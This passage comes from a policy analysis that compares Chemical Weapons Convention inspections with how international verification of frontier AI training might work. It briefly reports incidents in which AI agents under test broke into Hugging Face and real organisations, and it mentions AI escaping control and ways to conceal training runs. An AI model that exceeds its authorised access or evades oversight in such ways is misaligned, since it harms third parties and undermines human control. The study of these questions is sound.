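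The other disputed motive was trade. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the CMA might hope to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber told the hearing that he was "outraged" by such claims and that the industry supported strict export controls. Companies did want to avoid the treaty's limits on trade with non-members. But the CMA had supported a ban since 1978, long before those limits existed, so trade better explains why it lobbied so urgently in 1997 than why it first supported a ban.

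According to Rotunda's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the vote was too close to call until shortly before the Senate approved the treaty. Industry support may therefore have decided it. Without that support, senators worried about business would have found it much easier to vote no.

### The drug companies' refusal

The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, also asked the Senate to approve the chemical treaty. A few years later it opposed routine visits under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, although it could accept investigations of suspected violations.

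Perry Robinson (1998) describes the draft protocol in *The CWC Verification Regime*. Vaccine makers would have had to declare their production sites. Other plants might also have had to declare if their fermenters, the tanks in which companies grow microbes, exceeded a total capacity threshold, but governments had not agreed whether to set it at 100 or 1,000 litres. Inspectors would have visited declared sites occasionally, without accusing anyone.

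Companies complained that this would be an entirely new kind of burden. Perry Robinson answered that the chemical treaty already covered them, because it applies to toxic products made by living organisms and allows challenge inspections almost anywhere. He was right about the law, but his answer didn't address the companies' worry. Few drug makers had any experience of routine chemical inspections, which had not yet reached plants making unlisted organic chemicals.

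Drug companies also had more to lose from inspections than chemical companies did. Some depend on a microbe they bred or engineered to make one product. A competitor might learn what is in a product from a stolen chemical sample, but with a few stolen cells it could grow its own supply of the microbe that makes the product. Drug companies also had no equivalent of Agent Orange in their past, so refusing visits did less damage to their reputation.

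In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, saying that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without doing enough to catch cheats, and the negotiations collapsed. Industry was not solely responsible, because the government had its own biological defence secrets to protect. But PhRMA also opposed the protocol, so an administration already inclined to refuse faced little pressure from business to accept.

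### What AI developers have offered

The leading AI developers began to invite more outside scrutiny in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

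OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can act cautiously on its own, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check whether it has.

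On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

An embedded evaluator could learn more than a chemical inspector, who leaves after a few days. But a developer can choose an evaluator it trusts, perhaps from an American non-profit, and can end the arrangement. Under an AI treaty, the inspector might be a Chinese official with a legal right to enter. Neither the pledges nor the accord shows that an American developer would accept such an inspector.

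The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a slightly better test, because it helps companies comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter includes independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned against requirements that could expose trade secrets, which was also the chemical companies' main worry.

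### What cloud providers have said

Cloud providers have been more divided about checks on their customers. In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft proposed that the companies behind powerful AI should know who their customers are, as banks must. Microsoft is a large cloud provider and an investor in OpenAI, so it would have carried out such checks and also had a stake in a company subject to them.

Trade associations for cloud companies objected when the US Commerce Department tried to require identity checks on all foreign customers. They argued that the checks would be expensive, that criminals could use false documents, and that honest customers might move to foreign providers to protect their privacy. As a concession, the department proposed in 2024 to let providers skip the standard checks if they had an approved programme to deter abuse.

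These objections concern cost and customers more than the provider's own secrets. A provider can disclose its chip counts without revealing anyone's model, but it can't easily promise a customer confidentiality while inspectors read the job logs. Providers would therefore have good reason to support a treaty that also covered their foreign competitors, because they would lose little business if customers could escape inspection only by moving to a country with few advanced chips.

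### Would the same motives work?

Reputation is the motive that has changed most in 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

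The pledges followed within about two months, so the incidents probably made outside scrutiny more attractive to both companies. But the incidents only partly replace the stigma of chemical weapons as a reason to accept inspection. A chemical company could condemn nerve gas, which it no longer made, and keep selling paint and pesticides. OpenAI can't improve its reputation that way, because the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from the same kind of technology it sells.

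A closer comparison is the industry's response to the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Four years later the CMA adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary programme to improve safety and environmental performance. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that participating companies improved their environmental performance no faster than other chemical firms. At the time, the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties. The White House accord includes an auditor, but Responsible Care's record is a reason to doubt that embarrassment alone will keep companies to their promises.

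AI companies would have less to gain in trade from accepting inspection than chemical companies did. American developers already have access to the best chips, so an AI treaty's trade limits would threaten them less than the Convention's limits threatened chemical exporters. Chip sellers and cloud providers might gain more, if joining the treaty made it easier for foreign customers to buy from them.

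AI companies want to help write the rules. Developers took part in discussions on the EU's code, much as chemical companies took part in the treaty talks in Geneva. AI companies also need rules that bind their competitors. The chemical associations asked for inspections of plants around the world partly so that Western companies wouldn't carry most of the burden. A frontier developer that slows down or reveals its plans could lose its lead within months, so it has even more reason to insist that rivals follow the same rules.

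The cost of inspection depends on what the inspectors check. Counting chips and reading job logs would cost little compared with a large data centre, but repeating part of a training run would cost more. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $420 million. Repeating 2.2% of it would add about $9 million, which a frontier developer could afford. But if the need for exact repetition slowed the whole run fivefold, as in Gensyn's experiment, the run would cost about $2.1 billion, which no developer would accept willingly.

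### The asset that fits on a drive

Johnson feared that an inspector would learn how Dixie made its chemicals. A competitor would still have needed a plant, raw materials and skilled staff to use that information. Someone who copied a frontier model's weights would need chips to run them, but could skip the training and most of the research.

AI developers therefore risk more from a single leak than most chemical companies do, and their position is closer to that of a drug maker with a valuable microbe. They could still accept some inspections, because a sealed computer that gives only yes-or-no answers could keep the weights away from inspectors. Johnson, by contrast, could not run a reactor without revealing its temperature to anyone who could see the gauges.

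Training methods would be harder to protect. An idea for using less computing power may fit in one sentence, so an inspector who interviewed staff or read a training record could remember it. For that kind of secret, a frontier developer is in much the same position as Dixie. Developers would probably accept chip counts and sealed tests long before they let a foreign inspector question their engineers.

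### How to recognise acceptance

AI companies could show they were serious about inspection by volunteering for trial inspections. Akzo hosted one eight years before the Senate voted on the convention, when nobody could force it to. A frontier developer and its cloud provider could do the same with one real training run and a team that included foreign experts. They would need to let the team publish what it found, what it couldn't check and how much the visit cost. A trial on an old model that the company no longer needed to protect would be much less informative.

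Companies could also support a law that gave inspectors a right of entry and penalised obstruction, as the CMA supported the legislation behind the chemical treaty. Cloud providers would have to change their contracts to allow inspections, and turn away large customers who refused them. Embedded evaluators would be stronger evidence of acceptance if a developer couldn't dismiss them for an unfavourable report or stop them from publishing it.

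Even then, companies might resist the most intrusive checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators expected inspectors to take samples regularly at commercial plants. After five years and more than 1,000 inspections, sampling was routine only where countries were destroying chemical weapons. Manley, then an OPCW official, put this down partly to equipment that could weigh up to 500 kg, but also to companies' fear that a full analysis would reveal valuable secrets. Companies that had accepted the treaty and let inspectors in still wanted sampling only as a last resort.

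## Where does the comparison fail for a general-purpose technology?

A system designed for chemicals might suit AI companies badly, even if they welcomed inspectors. The Convention's designers faced a similar doubt about their own model, the IAEA's nuclear inspections. At the start of the 1990s, while diplomats were still negotiating the Convention, Mullen's *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention* reviewed the IAEA's experience for Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, and concluded that nuclear inspection was not a direct model for chemistry. Most nuclear facilities have one use, while a chemical plant may have many. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that instruments can detect without opening a container, and they remain available to inspectors for years. Most chemicals have no such signature, and a factory may turn them into something else within days.

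The negotiators adapted what they could and went ahead. Differences between chemistry and AI therefore don't by themselves rule out the Convention's inspections as a model, because it may be possible to design around some of them.

### Inspection without a ban

The Convention's inspectors check compliance with a ban with a long history. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, and the Geneva Protocol followed in 1925. Governments have no comparable agreement on what AI must not be or do. Scher and colleagues would forbid superintelligence and the EU forbids social scoring, but neither rule has worldwide support. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes AI as an "enabling technology" rather than a military one, which makes it hard to fit into treaties about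 weapons.

Inspection can come before a ban, however. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and its early inspections covered only research reactors. An AI agreement could likewise start without a ban. Daley imagines one in which the United States and China could keep training models, but each would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it.

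Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if both countries expect the competition to continue and neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that thought its lead would be decisive would rather keep its plans secret. The bargain would also give inspectors no grounds to object to a dangerous model that its developer had declared properly.

### Testing a drum and testing a model

An inspector can test a drum for thiodiglycol and another laboratory can confirm the result, but a model's danger can change with the tools and instructions people give it and with any later training. Shoker and colleagues note that developers often discover new capabilities only through further testing after training.

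The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model breaks into a test computer on one attempt in ten. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

An inspector could honestly report either 10% or 88%. Governments would have to decide which figure mattered based on how many attempts they expect an attacker to make.

Purpose also matters in chemical inspections, but inspectors mostly avoid having to judge it because they can compare quantities with declared uses. Mullen credits part of the IAEA's success to similar restraint, since its inspectors looked for missing nuclear material and did not inquire into governments' intentions. He adds that governments prefer a technical system with clear limits to one that relies heavily on political judgement.

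AI inspectors could follow this example by checking how much training took place and whether the model tested was the one in use. A separate panel could then judge the danger. This would make the inspectors' job manageable, but a good inspection report wouldn't mean that the model was safe, and the public could easily think it did.

### From medicine to hacking in an afternoon

A computing cluster can switch from searching for new drugs to running hacking software within hours, with no visible change to the building. Some chemical plants also switch products often, but making a weapon would usually require different raw materials, thorough cleaning and perhaps corrosion-resistant equipment, any of which an inspector might notice.

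Daley draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe into how easily outsiders can tell permitted from forbidden activity, and how closely a technology is tied to ordinary industry. Fixed missile silos are easy to recognise and have no commercial customers. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, often in a building that also holds unrelated trade secrets. Daley puts large AI clusters between the two because they are easy to see from outside but have mixed uses.

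Although the switch takes hours, training a frontier model takes weeks. The frontier run in the earlier example occupied 100,000 chips for 35 days, so an inspector who missed the start would still have time to notice it. But an attacker could misuse a finished model for an afternoon and then return the chips to drug research, and a routine inspection would probably miss it. The cloud provider would be more likely to notice because it can monitor customers every day.

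### Copies that leave the original behind

Controls on chemical production also help control possession, because somebody has to make every kilogram of an agent, store it and replace it after use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that model weights have no such physical limits. Inspectors could therefore confirm every detail of a training run and still not know how many copies of the model existed.

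The destruction of an AI model is harder to verify than the destruction of a chemical weapon. OPCW inspectors can watch a furnace burn a tonne of mustard agent and subtract a tonne from the country's stock. If they watched a developer erase a forbidden model, they still wouldn't know whether another copy existed abroad.

Running a copy of an AI model requires chips. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and serving millions of users would take far more, but a 70-billion-parameter model would fit on two. Controlling hardware can therefore limit how widely someone uses a forbidden model, but a small group might need only a few chips to run one. Someone who copies a model's weights already has the finished product, whereas a recipe for a nerve agent spreads as easily as a file but its reader still has to buy the ingredients and make the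 agent without being killed by it.

### Occasional visits and weekly updates

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the Convention's 1997 procedures largely still work because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months. The Novichok dispute shows that they overstate the case for chemical weapons, but the contrast with AI is fair. Some developers update their software every week, so an inspector's report might describe a model that customers no longer use.

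Mullen considered a milder version of this problem, in which inspectors often have only a short time between a chemical's production and its consumption. He suggested automatic measurements on the production line, more surveillance, and random visits at short notice.

AI inspectors could also combine continuous monitoring with visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. A power sensor can stay in place when the software changes, though experts may have to change how they interpret its readings. Until such equipment exists, giving inspectors more access could partly make up for its absence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for immature technology.

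### Where AI is easier than chemistry

AI hardware is easier to account for than chemicals, because inspectors can count chips one by one. Mullen explains that most nuclear facilities hold separate items, such as fuel assemblies. Only about 60 of the 500 facilities that the IAEA then inspected processed material in bulk, but they took up a disproportionate share of its effort. Most chemical plants also handle materials in bulk, so measurement error can hide a loss. An inspector who finds 9,990 chips where there should be 10,000 knows that ten are missing. Chips also stay in use for years, whereas thiodiglycol is used up in making ink.

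The largest data centres are few and conspicuous, need large power connections, and depend on a small number of chip suppliers. By contrast, a chemist could make a small amount of nerve agent in an ordinary laboratory. Daley calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" that can generate evidence before the model is finished. The machines also automatically log far more about their work than a batch sheet records about a chemical reaction, although the company controls those logs and could alter them.

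MIRI's draft would strengthen these advantages by requiring clusters to be in declared sites, which would make a large cluster anywhere else a violation in itself. Scher and colleagues compare this rule with the Convention's treatment of chemical weapons factories. Governments declared 97 of these factories and could not lawfully do the same work elsewhere. The comparison is loose because most of the factories were to be destroyed, whereas the data centres would keep operating.

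Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation would include developing ways to inspect chips that protect confidential information, and setting up a limited early system that governments could quickly expand. Most of this work is unfinished. The physical advantages also apply mainly to the largest training runs, and will shrink as algorithms improve.

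### Inspecting what a plant could make

The Convention's closest precedent for AI is its class of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Negotiators added this class in the early 1990s after learning that Saddam Hussein had used Iraqi pesticide plants to make chemical weapons agents, according to the National Academies. Until then, they had planned inspections only for facilities known to produce listed chemicals.

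Under the OPCW's guidelines, the briefing at the start of a visit should cover what kinds of reaction the plant uses, whether it runs continuously or in batches, whether it can make several products, and what its equipment is made of. These details help show how easily somebody could convert the plant to make weapons. At a data centre, inspectors could ask about the number of chips, their memory and the speed of the connections between them. Ten thousand chips with fast links are much better suited to training one large model than the same chips in a hundred separate groups.

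The Convention is less helpful for deciding which sites to cover, because its thresholds for "other chemical production facilities" measure the previous year's output instead of capacity. A plant that could make 5,000 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals but made only 150 would not be covered. A data centre can change its work too quickly for last year's use to be a safe guide, so an AI agreement should count installed chips, including idle ones.

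The comparison fails more seriously once inspectors are inside. An OCPF is open to inspection because of what it could make, but inspectors there still look for Schedule 1 chemicals, and finding one would be the most serious result. AI inspectors would have no equivalent list, so the treaty would need to define a different violation for them to look for. The simplest would be an undeclared training run above a compute threshold. The OCPF rule is a good precedent for inspecting a general-purpose facility without suspecting its owner of wrongdoing, but it doesn't help inspectors decide whether a declared model is dangerous.

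### The Uppsala study

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University published the most direct attempt to design AI inspections from the record of arms control. The work began in a two-day research sprint that April at the university's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. They used the centre's database of arms control agreements, which goes back to 1817 (Alva Myrdal Centre, *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*). They sampled 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

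Treaty inspections can be carried out by governments inspecting one another, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation that takes on the work. In treaties between two countries, governments inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms studied. In treaties with more members, organisations carried out inspections in 47.4% of mechanisms, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties.

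Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected one another. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals, and the 337 facilities that monitor for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In the study, all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as a country's own satellites, and all seven bans on concealment were in two-country treaties.

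Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons the comparison with AI fails. AI has wider civilian uses, its specialists can earn much more in industry, and its capabilities change faster. On civilian uses, they contrast a GPU cluster with sarin, which exaggerates the difference. Thiodiglycol or phosgene would be a fairer comparison because both have civilian uses.

The proposed organisation would resemble the OPCW in its institutions and its dealings with industry, but would emphasise sensors, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does. Verification would have three layers: continuous remote monitoring, partly of data that operators volunteer; visits to the most important sites and to any where something looks wrong; and challenge inspections. Certain computing anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

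### Do the data support the design?

Another team from the sprint, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, analysed the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements instead of 33. Their percentages give these totals:

| Who inspects | Two-country treaties | Treaties with more members |
|---|---|---|
| Governments inspect one another | 58 | 20 |
| An institution inspects | 3 | 18 |
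| Total | 61 | 38 |

Even in treaties with more than two members, governments inspected each other slightly more often than institutions inspected them. The table therefore gives only modest support for a new inspectorate. The practical argument is better, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise and governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

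The remote monitoring result rests on few cases, since only 21 of the 99 mechanisms used an institution. If just five of those 21 and two of the other 78 had remote monitoring, the rate would be about nine times as high for mechanisms that used an institution. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent pieces of evidence, because several can come from one treaty, whose negotiators agreed on them together.

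The test-ban treaty is also an uncertain guide. Its sensors can detect a distant explosion without the help of the country that caused it, while a network for monitoring AI would depend on electricity companies, chip sellers, cloud providers and volunteers. Because the treaty has never entered into force, its organisation has not been able to send inspectors to investigate a suspicious event, so its combination of sensors and visits remains untested.

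No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection of another member under the Convention, a weakness that automatic triggers would address. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments don't demand these inspections when a violator has a powerful friend. That can't be the whole explanation, because members without powerful friends haven't faced one either. To make triggers automatic, governments would have to agree how unusual a reading must be before it prompts a visit, and each would have reason to protect its own companies.

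More fundamentally, the database describes how negotiators wrote treaties, and the study doesn't test whether the inspections caught violators. This evidence can show that a design has precedents, but the case for this design rests mainly on its authors' judgement.

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), another team at the sprint, drew different lessons in *Trust but Quantify*. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The first START treaty scored about 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19. They found that agreements among many countries had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous, and they expect AI oversight to rely more on reporting than on deep access. The scores depend on weights they chose. The Iran nuclear deal complicates their conclusion because it scored about 49 even though it involved several governments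 and relied on IAEA inspectors. However, Iran alone had to accept most of the scrutiny.

Chennery and colleagues propose that governments first oversee AI laboratories directly and build an international inspectorate later. This would produce useful experience sooner, but it would give other countries little assurance in the meantime.

### How much verification is enough?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

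Supporters of imperfect verification argue that it only has to serve its political purpose. UK government guidance describes chemical inspections as a way to build confidence and deter violations, which doesn't require catching every violation. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, set a stricter standard, which was that verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A country could still accept undetected cheating if it was too small to matter.

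A system must also be acceptable to the countries it covers. Mullen quotes an American official who said in 1967 that perfect procedures did little good if only a fifth of people accepted them. Stricter checks may deter fewer countries than this implies. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between tougher verification and failure to ratify in a database of 128 agreements. But a comparison of completed agreements would miss negotiations that failed, such as those for the biological weapons protocol, which collapsed in 2001. The paper also warns that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with looser rules.

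The opposing view is that a small breach could matter far more in AI. A hidden 100 kg of mustard agent could kill people but would be unlikely to change the balance of power. One hidden training run could produce a model that its owner then copied many times. If that model gave its owner a lasting lead, or escaped human control as Scher and colleagues fear, the first breach might be the only one that mattered. Daley adds that a system that detects a run after the owner has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

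A simple calculation shows why the two sides want such different levels of certainty. Suppose a violator gains G if nobody notices and loses L if inspectors catch it in time. Cheating has a negative expected value only if the chance of detection, p, is high enough:

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, a detection chance above 50% is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must be above 90%, and if it is 99 times the loss, above 99%. Somebody who expects AI to give a decisive advantage will estimate the gain as very high. Detection that comes too late doesn't count towards the detection chance.

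But a demand for near certainty can also prevent any agreement. During the test-ban debates, opponents stressed that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but Daley explains that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Critics of an AI treaty could similarly cite hypothetical ways to hide a training run. Each further demand for access would make the other side more afraid of spying, and so more likely to refuse.

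Al Ramiah and colleagues claim that the OPCW's combination of declarations, inspections and sampling makes it difficult to keep a chemical weapons programme secret. Syria's eleven years of concealment are a reason to doubt that this is enough for a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe. Imperfect verification could still be worthwhile for an agreement that only required countries to announce large training runs. A missed run would leave them no worse informed than they are now, provided they did not treat the agreement as proof that every run had been announced. A ban on superintelligence would need monitoring during training and a response to violations within days.

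Governments gave nuclear inspectors much stronger powers partly because earlier inspections had failed. Baker writes that the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. AI inspectors could learn from their mistakes in the same way if rivals can catch up within months with a country that cheats, but they might not have the chance if one successful violation could give a country a permanent lead.
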